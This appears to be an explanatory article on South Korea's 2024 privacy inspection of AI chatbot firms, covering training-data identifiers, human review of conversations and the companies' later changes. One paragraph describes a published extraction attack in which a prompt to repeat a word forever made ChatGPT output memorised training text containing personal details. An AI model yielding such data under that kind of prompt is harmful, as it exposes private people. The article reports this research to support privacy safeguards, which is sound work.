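# South Korea's March 2024 privacy inspection of AI chatbot companies

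## The regulator, the law and how the inspection came about

On 27 March 2024 South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), voted to recommend privacy improvements to six companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Naver and Wrtn Technologies. Each company either builds large language models (LLMs), the programs trained on very large amounts of text that chatbots run on, or offers services based on them. The vote ended an inspection that had begun in November 2023. The PIPC did not fine the companies or order them to do anything. It published a statement the next day, which the news service MLex summarised in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024).

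### The PIPC and its law

The PIPC enforces the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), South Korea's general privacy law, which dates from 2011. According to the English text in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011), the PIPC sits under the Prime Minister but works independently. It has nine commissioners, of whom only the chair and vice chair are permanent. The President appoints all nine, but parties in the National Assembly pick five of them, including three picked by parties other than the President's. Decisions need a majority of the commissioners present. A 2020 amendment gave the PIPC the rank of a central government agency.

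PIPA defines personal information as anything about a living individual that identifies that person, alone or when easily combined with other information. Processing covers everything from collection and storage to output and destruction. So a developer that copies web pages with people's names in them is processing personal information, and so is a chatbot operator that stores what its users type about themselves. Anyone who processes personal information for business must collect only what the purpose requires and publish a privacy policy. People also have rights over their data, including the right to learn how a company uses it and to ask for its erasure.

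The PIPC worked on the inspection with the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), a public body that handles much of the technical side of the country's privacy and security oversight.

### The resident registration number

The most important personal data in this story is the resident registration number, a 13-digit number that every South Korean resident has. The first six digits are the date of birth and the seventh shows the holder's sex. People normally keep the number for life, and banks, employers, the tax office and the health insurance system all use it to distinguish people who share a name.

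In *생성형 AI의 위협과 개인정보 자기통제권 보호 방안*, KISA researcher Jae-young Jang writes that in the early days of the Korean web, portals such as Naver and Daum required real-name verification at sign-up, and some websites checked identity by asking for the registration number. On those sites, a stranger who had someone's name and number could impersonate them. Many site operators also ended up with copies of the number, which is much harder to replace than a password if it leaks.

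PIPA now treats the registration number far more strictly than ordinary personal data. Under Article 24-2, a company may process it only if a statute or similar rule specifically requires or allows this, if it is urgently needed to protect someone's life, body or property, or if the PIPC has issued a notice covering a comparable case. The person's consent is not enough. Companies that hold these numbers must encrypt them. None of these exceptions seems to cover numbers that an LLM developer's software collected from the open web, so a registration number in training data (the text a model learns from) is a bigger legal problem than a name.

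### From a ChatGPT fault to an inspection

The inspection goes back to 20 March 2023, when a software bug in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, showed some paying subscribers' details to other users. The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* puts the exposure between 5 p.m. that day and 2 a.m. the next, and traces it to an unknown bug in an open-source cache, a temporary store that OpenAI had added to make the service faster. The details included names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards. The bug exposed the data of about 1.2% of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, worldwide. The PIPC counted 687 of them in South Korea.

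Italy blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and Canada and France opened investigations soon after. By 6 April, within three weeks of the bug, the PIPC was checking whether the leak had reached Korean users, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Korea Also Examines Whether ChatGPT Violates Personal Information Privacy*. An official said that the PIPC would look closely at whether PIPA could apply to OpenAI, a foreign operator. The PIPC also planned to examine ChatGPT's training data once it had finished with the leak. The leak had nothing to do with training data, but training data became the main issue in the 2024 findings.

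The leak case ended in late July 2023, when the PIPC fined OpenAI 3.6 million won ($2,829) for not reporting the leak within 24 hours of discovering it. The PIPC imposed no penalty for poor security because, after consulting a panel of technical experts about the bug, it concluded that OpenAI had not neglected the protective measures generally expected. The Korea Times headline, *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users*, was therefore not quite accurate about the reason for the fine.

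The PIPC also found other gaps. OpenAI's privacy policy existed only in English, and the sign-up process had no separate step for consent. It was unclear which contractors handled data for the company, how it destroyed data, and who represented it in South Korea. OpenAI barred children under 13, but Korean law requires a guardian's consent for anyone under 14. OpenAI replied that it was new to running a global service and promised to work with the PIPC to comply with the Korean rules. A revised version of those rules was due to take effect on 15 September.

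The PIPC recommended that OpenAI fix these things and, in the same announcement, said it would inspect the main Korean and foreign AI services, including ChatGPT. The title of the press release mentioned the plan. The PIPC also told OpenAI to cooperate actively with the inspection.

The PIPC set out its general approach to AI in an August 2023 policy paper, "Safe Use of Personal Information in the Age of AI". The commission promised to regulate by principles rather than detailed rules, and the paper covered AI systems from planning and data collection to training and service. The inspection started that November. In February 2024 the PIPC named AI as one of three new industries its investigations would focus on that year.

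### What the PIPC can ask for and what it can order

The July 2023 plan depended on a recent change in the law. On 14 March 2023, six days before the ChatGPT fault, a National Assembly revision of PIPA added Article 63-2 on preliminary inspections. Jeon and Rhee note in *A Legal and Technical Analysis for Establishing Privacy Policies* (2024) that the revised Act took effect on 15 September 2023. The PIPC had therefore held the new power for about two months when it began work on the AI companies.

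A normal investigation under Article 63 starts from a suspected violation or a complaint. The PIPC can open a preliminary inspection without either if it sees a high risk of privacy harm and wants to find weaknesses before anything goes wrong. This suited LLMs fairly well in 2023, when the regulator had many concerns about training data but, apart from OpenAI's payment leak, few Korean incidents to investigate.

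The measures that can follow an inspection vary a good deal in force. Article 7-9 of PIPA lists them separately, and the commissioners have to vote on each.

The PIPC's mildest measure is an improvement recommendation under Article 61, which does not presuppose that the company has broken the law. The PIPC asks the company to improve the way it handles personal data, and the company must make a sincere effort and report back on what it has done. PIPA sets no fine for a company that declines, but the company risks a full investigation under Article 63, which can lead to penalties if the PIPC finds a violation. The PIPC used this measure in March 2024. It also issues recommendations to companies whose privacy policies score badly in its evaluations, and Jeon and Rhee cite Article 61(2) as the basis for these.

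A corrective recommendation is a different measure with a very similar name. The PIPC issues it under Article 63-2(2) when a preliminary inspection has found an actual violation. The company has ten days to say whether it accepts. If it accepts, the law treats the recommendation as a formal corrective order. If it refuses, or accepts and then does nothing, the PIPC can open a full investigation. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek received a corrective recommendation in 2025.

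Under Article 64, the PIPC can issue a corrective order requiring a company to stop an infringement, suspend its processing of the data or take other steps to fix the problem. As the law stood in 2024, a company that disobeyed the order faced an administrative fine of up to 30 million won under Article 75.

News reports tend to use the word "fine" for two separate financial penalties. Administrative fines under Article 75 have fixed ceilings and often punish procedural failures, such as the late reporting for which OpenAI was fined 3.6 million won. Penalty surcharges under Article 64-2 are for serious violations and can reach 3% of a company's total turnover. The law firm Lee & Ko explains in Chambers' *Recent Developments in South Korean TMT Regulations* (2025) that the 2023 revision made these surcharges much heavier. The PIPC now starts from total revenue instead of the revenue connected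 with the violation, and the company has to prove which revenue to exclude. In November 2024 Meta had to pay about 21.6 billion won, mainly for collecting and using sensitive data without a legal basis. According to the PIPC's *What's New*, the record is 624.681 billion won, against the online retailer Coupang over data breaches.

The March 2024 decision was mild compared with those sums. It still appears under "enforcement actions" in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* (2024), so a reader who saw only that heading could easily mistake it for a sanction. The report is a survey by the Assembly, the international forum of privacy regulators, and the PIPC contributed an answer.

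### Six companies, or ten

The PIPC's answer to that survey describes the six as businesses that develop or deploy LLMs or provide AI services powered by them, but does not say which do which. OpenAI, Google and Meta train their own models (the GPT, Gemini and Llama families). So does Naver, the operator of South Korea's largest search portal, whose model is HyperCLOVA X. Microsoft was inspected mainly as a service provider, since its Copilot assistant ran on OpenAI's models. Wrtn Technologies (뤼튼), a Seoul start-up, offered a chatbot app built on other companies' models. The Asia Business Daily's *Can AI Company Employees See My Conversations with the Chatbot?* calls Wrtn "Lunit Technologies" in English because of a machine translation error. Lunit is a medical AI company that was not involved in the inspection.

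In February 2024, while the inspection was still going on, The Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Conducts Personal Data Self-Determination Rights Audit for AI Developers* reported that the PIPC was inspecting around ten companies. It named Naver, Google and Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app but is not among the six.

The figure of ten was probably right. The law firm Shin & Kim, where a former PIPC chairman works, wrote in its newsletter *개인정보보호위원회, ‘AI 개발서비스를 위한 공개된 개인정보 처리 안내서’ 배포* (July 2024) that the PIPC had inspected ten operators of LLM services in South Korea, and that three of them, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had received recommendations about training data. The simplest explanation for the different numbers is that the PIPC inspected ten companies, made recommendations to six, and criticised three of those six over training data. But this is a reconstruction. The PIPC's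 survey answer mentions only an inspection of six businesses, and neither it nor Shin & Kim names the other four or explains what happened to them. Kakao may have been inspected without criticism, or it may have dropped out of the inspection.

### The verdict

The PIPC concluded that the companies as a group generally met PIPA's basic requirements. But it found shortcomings in how they handled personal data in training sets, what they told users about employees and contractors reading their conversations, their measures to prevent and respond to privacy harm, and their transparency more broadly.

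The choice of measure fits that verdict. Under Article 63-2, the PIPC could have issued a corrective recommendation if it had concluded that one of the six companies was violating PIPA, but it chose the milder measure for all of them. This does not certify that every company complied, because "generally met" allows for exceptions and describes the group rather than any one company.

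## Resident registration numbers and other personal data in training data

The PIPC warned that the text that AI developers copy from the open web as training data could include resident registration numbers and credit card numbers. It criticised OpenAI, Google and Meta for doing too little to remove such identifiers before training their models.

The Asia Business Daily reported this accurately in the body of its article, but the heading above it made a stronger claim: "AI Training Data Includes Resident Registration Numbers and Other Information". This implies that officials found Koreans' numbers in the companies' datasets. They may have, but no published account of the decision shows it. The newspaper article, MLex's summary of the PIPC's statement and Shin & Kim's newsletter don't explain whether the PIPC searched the datasets, tried to get numbers out of the chatbots or relied on the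 companies' answers, and none of them gives a count.

This is a guess about the method, but the PIPC could have reached its criticism without seeing any resident registration numbers, for instance by asking each developer to describe its filters and learning that they did little about Korean identifiers.

Canada's privacy regulators documented far more than the PIPC did. They opened a joint investigation of OpenAI in May 2023, after a complaint. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, one issue was whether OpenAI had a legitimate basis for training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on personal data scraped from the web. The regulators presented their findings in a formal report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). That process took three years, while the PIPC dealt with six companies in under five months.

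### From a web page to a chatbot's answer

Suppose a hiking club put its membership list online, with names and resident registration numbers, and forgot about it. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page, finds the list. An AI developer may run its own crawler or download a public archive such as Common Crawl. Either way, the copy remains even if the club deletes the page the next day.

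The developer then filters the collected data to remove menus, computer code, duplicates and spam. This is the last good chance to remove the registration numbers, and the PIPC wanted the companies to do more at this stage. Much of the filtering is meant to remove low-quality text, though, and a spam filter may not remove a neat list of names and numbers.

Training software splits the text into short chunks called tokens, so a 13-digit number becomes several tokens. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the model's internal values (its weights) to make the right token more likely. The model holds no separate copy of the membership list. A line that occurs once usually cannot be recovered, but the model memorises some passages and can reproduce the rest exactly when given the opening words. Repeated text is more likely to be memorised, so a list that ten other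 sites have copied is a bigger risk than a list on one obscure page. Larger models also tend to memorise more.

The chatbot outputs the number if a user's question resembles the text that preceded it in training, such as the club's name followed by a member's name. Companies train their chatbots to refuse such requests and can also check answers before the user sees them, but neither measure removes the number from the model. In his article on generative AI and control over personal data, KISA's Jang describes filters that block text matching the pattern of a registration or card number.

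A 13-digit number in a chatbot's answer does not prove that the model memorised it, because a model can also make up a plausible one. A chatbot that searches the web can also get the number from the hiking club's page while answering, rather than from its training data.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong et al., 2025) audited CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images scraped from the web. In about 0.1% of the dataset, the audit found thousands of identity documents, including images of credit cards, passports and driving licences. It also found more than 800 job applications, such as CVs and cover letters, that the researchers could link to real people. The dataset's makers had used software to blur faces, but the audit estimated that it had missed about 102 million of them. CommonPool is not the training set of any company in the Korean inspection, and it serves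 mainly to train image models. Still, the findings suggest that the PIPC's "could" was cautious, since it would be surprising if a web-scale text collection with plenty of Korean in it contained no registration numbers.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could leak memorised text despite its training to behave as a polite assistant. They asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes began to output passages from its training data, which the researchers confirmed by matching them word for word against a huge collection of web text. For about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. Of the outputs they tested for personal details, 16.9% contained memorised personal details. They published this in November 2023, the month the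 PIPC's inspection began. The result is a good argument for removing identifiers before training, since OpenAI's protections at the output stage had failed against a simple prompt.

### How a removal filter works

A registration number has a fixed format, which makes it easier to find than a name or an address. A simple program can search for six digits, a hyphen and seven more digits. If the number dates from before October 2020, the program can also test the last digit, which is a check digit calculated from the other twelve. The program multiplies the twelve digits by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 2, 3, 4 and 5, adds up the products, divides the sum by 11 and subtracts the remainder from 11. The last digit of the result should match the check digit.

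Take the invented number 009900-123456, which cannot belong to anyone because no year has a 99th month:

| Digit | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 36 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 30 |

The products add up to 175. Dividing by 11 gives 15 with a remainder of 10, and 11 minus 10 is 1, so the complete number would be 009900-1234561. With any other last digit, the string would fail the test. (Keeping only the last digit matters when the remainder is 0 or 1. The subtraction then gives 11 or 10, and the check digit is 1 or 0.)

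The test gets rid of many false alarms. Out of a million random 13-digit strings, about 36,500 begin with a possible date. About 14,600 of those also have a seventh digit from 1 to 4, the range for Korean citizens born since 1900. Only about 1,460 also pass the check-digit test.

The check-digit test does not work for newer numbers. Under the old system, the last six digits included a code for the place of registration and ended with a check digit. In October 2020 the government replaced all six with random digits for newly issued numbers. People who already had a number kept it, so the new format belongs mostly to children born since then, along with people who have changed their number. A random last digit matches the old formula one time in ten, so a filter that requires a valid check digit will miss about nine in ten of the new numbers.

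A developer can drop the check-digit test, but the filter will then flag more harmless numbers. If it accepts any 13 digits, with or without a hyphen, it will flag the ISBN of every recent book. Checking whether the first six digits could be a birth date excludes ISBNs, because they start with 978 or 979 and their third and fourth digits can never be a month. The filter can still flag order numbers that start with the date.

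For training data, the looser filter still seems the better choice. Replacing an order number with a placeholder by mistake does almost no harm to a model, whereas a leaked registration number can cause trouble for decades. The developer can also reduce false alarms by looking for nearby words such as 주민등록번호 ("resident registration number"). Neither version will find a number that a web page has split across table cells or that appears only in a scanned image. Payment card numbers are a little easier to detect because their check digit, which uses a different formula, still works.

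### Lists of exposed pages

The PIPC also looked for exposed personal data itself, and in March 2024 it decided to give the companies the web addresses where it had found Koreans' data. A developer can leave a listed page out of its next dataset even if its own filter would have missed the data there, for example because of how a resident registration number was formatted.

The measure later became part of a standard set of protections. By the time the PIPC announced its findings on DeepSeek in April 2025, the company had agreed to follow the March 2024 protections. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) describes these as KISA guidelines under which companies must "delete pages" that expose registration numbers, phone numbers or bank details. A chatbot company cannot delete somebody else's web page, so this presumably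 means deleting the company's copy or keeping the page out of training.

In October 2024 the PIPC proposed to share data regularly with OpenAI, Google and Meta to keep exposed personal information out of AI training, according to MLex's *South Korea taps AI, Big Tech to combat personal-data exposure* (2024). It had criticised the same three companies in March. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PIPC order on strengthening responses to online personal information exposure* dates the decision to 23 October. Despite the word "order" in that title, the decision was mainly a plan for the PIPC's own work with internet companies and the police.

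Most of the plan concerned removing exposed data from the web. Naver, Kakao, Google and Meta were to help, and the PIPC wanted to use AI to find personal data in images and videos. It aimed to cut the average time to take content down from 24.8 days to 18.9 days by 2025. Lee (2024), in *South Korea moves to curb AI-era personal data exposure with tech giants*, called the plan the country's "most aggressive push yet" against such threats. Crawlers would still have plenty of time to copy a page in 18.9 days, which is a good reason to send its address to AI developers as well as to the site's owner.

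The lists cover only the pages that the PIPC has found, so they may miss a copy of the same membership list at another address. A developer that bought or downloaded text without a record of where each passage came from cannot match that text against a list of addresses. The lists are also sensitive, because until the pages come down they show where to find people's resident registration numbers.

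Removing some people's data can also lead a model to memorise other personal details that it had not memorised before. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), by Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, reports this effect and also finds that adding some people's details increased the memorisation of other people's details by as much as 7.5 times. A developer that has removed the listed pages should therefore still test the new model for leaks.

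A list of web addresses containing personal data is of little use once a model has been trained. The developer can delete those pages from its stored dataset, but this doesn't change the model's weights. Jang (2024) explains in *Considerations for the Improving Domestic Personal Information Protection Act* that deleting the information properly means retraining the model, which for an LLM takes a great deal of money and computing power. PIPA doesn't account for this difficulty. It requires companies to delete personal data promptly and make sure nobody can recover it.

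Jang suggests filtering the information out of answers as a temporary measure and removing it when the model is next retrained. Developers can also fine-tune a model, giving it a shorter round of extra training so that it avoids revealing personal data. A third technique, machine unlearning, aims to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch, but in 2025 Jang still described it as a subject of research. The PIPC seems to have accepted these limits. Its chair, Song Kyung-hee, told Money Today in August 2026 that people would have a right to delete personal data used in AI training, but that the PIPC would not require unlearning in every case and would put filtering and fine-tuning first (*Song Kyung-hee*, 2026). Someone whose number is already in a model may therefore have to rely on the company to keep the model from revealing it.

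### Whether developers need consent

Better filters would still leave open whether developers may train on the rest of the personal data they find online. A web-scale dataset contains the names, jobs and opinions of millions of people, and no developer could ask them all for consent. The March 2024 recommendations dealt with how companies should protect such data. The PIPC addressed the legal basis more fully in a guide to processing publicly available personal data for AI, which it released on 17 July 2024.

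The guide covers personal data that anyone can lawfully access. According to Shin & Kim, this includes data on websites and blogs, in Wikipedia and Common Crawl, in books and broadcasts, and in records that must be published by law. Data counts even if someone other than the person it describes published it. Private conversations and posts visible only to a limited group do not count. The guide applies to both training and running AI services. It also applies to foreign companies that serve people in South Korea or process their data in ways that affect them.

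The PIPC's answer is that developers can use such data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" under Article 15(1)6 of PIPA. They have to meet three conditions:

- **A legitimate purpose.** A company's commercial interest can qualify, and so can wider benefits to society. The PIPC advises developers to define the purpose as specifically as possible, so "improving AI" would be a weak description.
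- **Necessity.** The data must be necessary for that purpose, substantially related to it and within a reasonable scope. Developers should decide in advance what they will collect and leave out data with little relevance to the model.
- **A clear balance in the developer's favour.** The developer's interest must clearly outweigh the rights of the people concerned. Relevant factors include the nature of the data, how widely it was available, how the developer processes it, whether people could have expected this use and what they can do to exercise their rights.

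The last condition is the difficult one. Jang gives examples of how these factors can favor or count against a developer. Information about a public figure weighs less heavily than sensitive information about a private person, and learning statistical patterns in text is less intrusive than profiling individuals. A developer has a weaker case if people posted something for one purpose and could not reasonably have expected its use in AI.

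If it is unclear whose interests prevail, the PIPC recommends that the developer take enough technical and organisational measures, and give people enough control over their data, to make its own interest clearly stronger. The PIPC does not require every safeguard in the guide, but Shin & Kim advise companies to adopt them actively and to consult the PIPC where questions remain, because in most cases it will be unclear whether a developer has met the legal test. Removing identifiers before training therefore protects people and also strengthens the developer's claim to use the remaining data without consent. A legitimate interest does not exempt the developer from PIPA's separate restriction on resident registration numbers.

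The main objection to the guide is that the PIPC relies too heavily on a very general clause. Jang, who works at KISA, points out that PIPA has no explicit provision on collecting public data for AI training. He accepts that the legitimate interest clause could apply, and he cites a 2016 Supreme Court judgment that allows the use of public personal data in keeping with its nature and the purpose of its publication. But he considers it risky to collect personal data freely from the web and train generative AI on that basis alone. South Korea's credit information law, by contrast, expressly allows companies to collect information that people have made public on social media. Jang would prefer a new provision in PIPA that builds on the court decisions.

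The objection is strong. The guide shows developers how the PIPC reads the law, which makes enforcement against a careful company less likely, but a court could read Article 15 differently. The PIPC kept the same legal basis in its August 2025 guidelines on generative AI. *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing*, published by the state institute KLRI in December 2025, reports that AI developers still named the unclear legal basis for using data without consent as their greatest difficulty.

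## Human review of conversations, safeguards and the companies' responses

Companies train chatbots on users' questions as well as web pages, and a person working for the company may read those questions. In March 2024 the PIPC found that users had little way of knowing this.

### Why people read the conversations

Companies use human review to find a chatbot's mistakes. Suppose a woman pastes in an email from her employer and asks how much severance pay she should get, and the chatbot leaves out a year of her service. A reviewer reads the stored exchange, notices the mistake and writes a correct answer. The question and corrected answer become a training example, and enough such examples improve the model's answers to similar questions. Reviewers may also compare several answers to one question so that further training can steer the model towards the better ones.

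The PIPC gave much the same account in comments that The Asia Business Daily quoted. It said that LLM providers employ reviewers who read questions and answers directly and make datasets from them. The companies use the datasets to train models, improve prompts (presumably the standing instructions for how a chatbot should behave) and improve their services.

In the severance example, the reviewer also reads the employer's email. The company can remove the woman's account name first, but the text may still include her name, her employer's name and her salary. The PIPC was concerned that people might enter sensitive details or whole emails without realising that anyone would see them. AI company employees can see users' chats, but the newspaper gives no figure for the share they read and describes no case of a reviewer misusing a conversation.

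### What the PIPC recommended

The PIPC wanted companies to tell users clearly that people may review their conversations, and The Asia Business Daily printed the PIPC's two sample notices. One appears at sign-up and covers the use of data for AI research. The other appears on the screen where users type and warns that a human reviewer processes the conversation. The second looks more useful, because someone may sign up months before pasting in a medical report and will hardly remember the first notice by then.

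In its answer to the Global Privacy Assembly survey, the PIPC added that companies should disclose both the review and its purpose, and should give users a choice about how their data is used. Singapore's regulator has taken a similar position on notices about AI. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026), it requires no standard format as long as the notice allows meaningful consent.

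The PIPC also asked companies to make the functions for deleting user input easier to find and use. Deletion helps most when done quickly, because removing an exchange from the chat history may not remove a copy that a reviewer has already put in a dataset. Neither The Asia Business Daily nor MLex reports whether the PIPC wanted companies to delete such copies too.

MLex lists three more recommendations. Companies should explain in more detail how they handle personal data, which matters because a general privacy policy for a search engine or office suite may barely cover chatbots. They should also add a function for reporting inappropriate answers and set up a process for quickly fixing weaknesses in both the service and its underlying model.

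Those two kinds of weakness need different repairs. The 2023 payment leak came from a bug in the service's software, which engineers could fix. The repeated-word trick that drew memorised text out of ChatGPT exposed a weakness in the model as well. An operator can block that request within days, but another request may bring out the same text.

### Same model, different safeguards

The inspection also found that services based on the same LLM differed in how well they protected personal and sensitive information from breaches. The Asia Business Daily does not name the services. ChatGPT, Copilot and Wrtn's app are the most likely candidates, because OpenAI's models powered more than one of them, but this is a guess.

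Such differences can arise even between chatbots built on the same model. For example, a user might ask two companies' chatbots for a private person's phone number. The first company has instructed its chatbot to refuse such requests and also screens its answers. The second has done neither, and has connected its chatbot to a web search, which finds the number. Since both chatbots use the same model, the second company cannot reasonably blame the model's maker for the result.

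The model's maker is also partly responsible, because an operator cannot remove a resident registration number from a model that someone else trained, and usually has no way of knowing it is there.

The PIPC's December 2024 model for managing AI privacy risks divides responsibility between developers and service providers, according to a Shin & Kim newsletter. Developers carry some responsibility because they decide the purpose, scope and means of the data processing. Service providers carry some responsibility for predicting and controlling the risks when the finished system produces results that affect people's rights.

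According to GRC Report's *South Korea's Privacy Regulator Steps In to Bring Order*, the PIPC's 2025 guidelines add a distinction between LLMs that a company uses as an outside service, ready-made models, and models that a company develops itself. A company has the least control over the first type and the most over the last, so it makes sense to expect different things of it in each case.

Informing users is also harder when an app uses an outside model, because the conversation passes through two companies. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* does not apply to content that OpenAI processes for business customers, for example through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI's agreements with those customers govern that content. Someone using another company's app that runs on an OpenAI model therefore cannot find out from OpenAI's consumer policy who may read the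 conversation, so the app's operator has to explain it.

### What the companies did

Naver is the only one of the six that The Asia Business Daily quoted. The company said it would keep working closely with the PIPC and put users' privacy first. That commits it to very little, but Naver later published a much more specific account. In its 2024 privacy report, Naver describes four main changes that it made in response to the March recommendations:

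- At sign-up, Naver tells users that people review conversations and why, and asks for consent. Where the consent is optional, it explains how to withdraw it at any time.
- A new guide, with a link at the bottom of the service and elsewhere, brings together how Naver's conversational AI handles personal data.
- People can report a problem without logging in. This lets someone who has never used the chatbot complain that it has exposed their data.
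- Naver handles weaknesses in its AI services and models under safety standards that it sets in advance. If a case requires a change to the model, a dedicated team assesses it and the company improves the LLM that its services share.

This is Naver's own account, but it explicitly links the changes to the inspection. The changes closely match the recommendations, except that Naver doesn't list easier deletion. It may have thought its deletion functions were already good enough. In November 2024 Naver also adopted internal AI privacy guidelines, with a checklist for its product teams. It based them on a PIPC self-assessment list and attributes them to the growing use of AI across the company, so they don't count as a result of the inspection. The report covers only 2024 and doesn't show what Naver tells users of its newer AI services.

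OpenAI's response is less clear. Its Korean privacy policy, as of late November 2026, does not mention the inspection. OpenAI may use conversations to train its models unless the user opts out. It does not train on Temporary Chat conversations, which do not appear in the user's history and are normally deleted within 30 days.

When a user deletes an ordinary chat, OpenAI promises to remove it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security, fraud and legal duties. The promise also does not cover a chat if the user has allowed training and OpenAI has already removed identifying details from the chat and separated it from the account. Opting out of training beforehand therefore protects a user better than deleting chats afterwards.

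Neither the policy nor OpenAI's *Korea Consent Form Information*, which Korean users must accept to register, mentions human reviewers. On a separate help page, OpenAI discloses that a limited number of authorised staff can access content and that it may send selected portions to service providers for "data annotation and safety purposes". Annotation means labelling data for training or testing, roughly the work the PIPC described. Unless ChatGPT's sign-up and input screens disclose this more clearly, OpenAI's notice still falls short of the PIPC's samples.

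Someone may still read a user's conversations after the user opts out of training, because OpenAI reserves the right to monitor content for fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

OpenAI does better on reporting. Its index of Korean help pages, *개인정보 보호 및 정책*, includes instructions for reporting conversations and requesting deletion of personal data. People can also ask OpenAI to correct or remove false information about them in ChatGPT's answers, although OpenAI takes its models' technical limits into account when considering these requests.

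None of this shows that OpenAI changed its practice because of the inspection. The earlier 1 April version of OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2026) lacked both the 30-day promise for ordinary chats and the current list of privacy controls. DigitalToday reporter Seulgi Son connects the April update with a legal deadline the next day for naming a representative in South Korea. OpenAI gives no reason in the policy for the later additions.

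Google was already fairly open about human review when the PIPC reached its decision. In its early 2024 privacy notice for Gemini, Google warned users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see, and disclosed that it could keep reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity. The PIPC's criticism of notice may therefore have applied less to Google than to some of the other companies, though its concern about deletion applied fairly well. In January 2026, the PIPC published instructions for using the training opt-outs in Gemini and ChatGPT.

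The recommendations on notice, deletion and reporting were relevant to Microsoft because it ran the Copilot service, regardless of who had trained the model. But other companies could download Meta's Llama models and run them on their own computers, where Meta would not see the conversations and could not add a notice to the screen. Wrtn had to explain how it handled conversations and what it passed on to the companies whose models it used.

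Neither The Asia Business Daily nor MLex reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta or Wrtn made any commitment or change in response. PIPA required each company to report back, so the PIPC should know what they did. All six companies attended a PIPC meeting on privacy policies in March 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* (2026), but their attendance is weak evidence that they had carried out the 2024 recommendations.

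### The burden on users

Notice and opt-out rely largely on the user to see the warning, understand it, find the right setting and change it before typing anything private. Most people will not do all that. The PIPC's *개인정보위, 2024년도 개인정보 처리방침 평가계획 확정* (2024) reports that only 34.9% of South Korean internet users check privacy policies. Asia Business Daily's *70% of Our Citizens Concerned About Personal Data Invasion* reported that in the PIPC's 2024 survey, nine in ten people recognised the importance of protecting personal data and seven in ten worried about AI's effect on privacy, but only half checked the details when consenting to the use of their data.

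Consent can also be close to a formality. OpenAI restricts registration for anyone who refuses its Korean consent form, so the real choice is a setting users have to find later.

The PIPC still relies on users to check their own settings. *Generative AI & privacy* (2026), a poster by the PIPC and CNIL, France's data protection authority, advises people to check the training settings and use a temporary mode if they can. A PIPC guide from May 2026 covers the same controls. Hye-sun Yoon, the law professor who heads the expert group that discussed the guide, acknowledged in DigitalToday that users find it hard to clearly understand what happens to their data.

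The PIPC has not made refusal the default, which would let a company train on a conversation only if the user had actively agreed. Under its August 2025 guidelines, companies may improve their AI services with data collected on the basis of consent, a contract or a legitimate interest. But they should delete or disguise registration, bank account and card numbers before training, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Companies Urged to Reduce Personal Data Risks* explains. This also protects people who never open the settings.

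There is a good argument for human review. A knowledgeable reviewer can spot mistakes that an automatic filter may miss because nobody anticipated them, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. Two of the PIPC's own recommendations depend on people reading at least some conversations, since somebody has to judge whether a reported answer is harmful and whether a fix has worked. Reviewing only the chats that users volunteer would leave gaps, because people who ask about an illness or a debt are probably among the least likely to share theirs, and a bad answer could hurt them badly.

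Companies have strong reasons to let reviewers read some conversations, but they should still remove personal details the reviewers don't need and tell users who will read the text. A reviewer checking medical advice, for example, rarely needs the patient's name and never needs a card number.

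## What followed, from 2024 to 2026

The PIPC does not appear to have publicly reported whether the six companies carried out the March 2024 recommendations. It has since published two general reports with very high compliance figures, but neither contains much information about this case.

### The compliance figures

On 11 December 2025 the PIPC announced results for 108 orders and recommendations whose deadlines had passed. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) quotes the PIPC as saying 95% had been "implemented". The count was 103, including cases in which the company had only submitted a plan. According to MLex's *South Korea flags 95% follow-through on privacy corrective orders* (2025), the deadlines fell between October 2024 and June 2025. A recommendation from March 2024 would be in that group only if the company had more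 than six months to act on it. Neither article mentions the LLM case.

The second report, from 13 May 2026, gives a figure of 211 out of 222, again counting plans. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026) states that the report covers orders issued between July and December 2025, so the figure cannot include the March 2024 recommendations.

The December report still gives a rough idea of how companies respond to this sort of request. It includes improvement recommendations made to cloud providers after a preliminary inspection, the same measure and type of inspection used for the AI chatbot companies in March 2024. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Naver Cloud had carried out all the recommendations, mainly by preparing security guidance for their customers. Google, Meta and Naver were also among the companies that had improved their social login services, which let people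 use one account to sign in to other sites.

Four of the six companies, or their cloud businesses, have acted on PIPC recommendations in other cases, so they probably did something about the 2024 recommendations too. But writing a guide for cloud customers is much easier than cleaning a web-scale dataset, and the PIPC can check the guide by reading it.

### Four more AI services in June 2024

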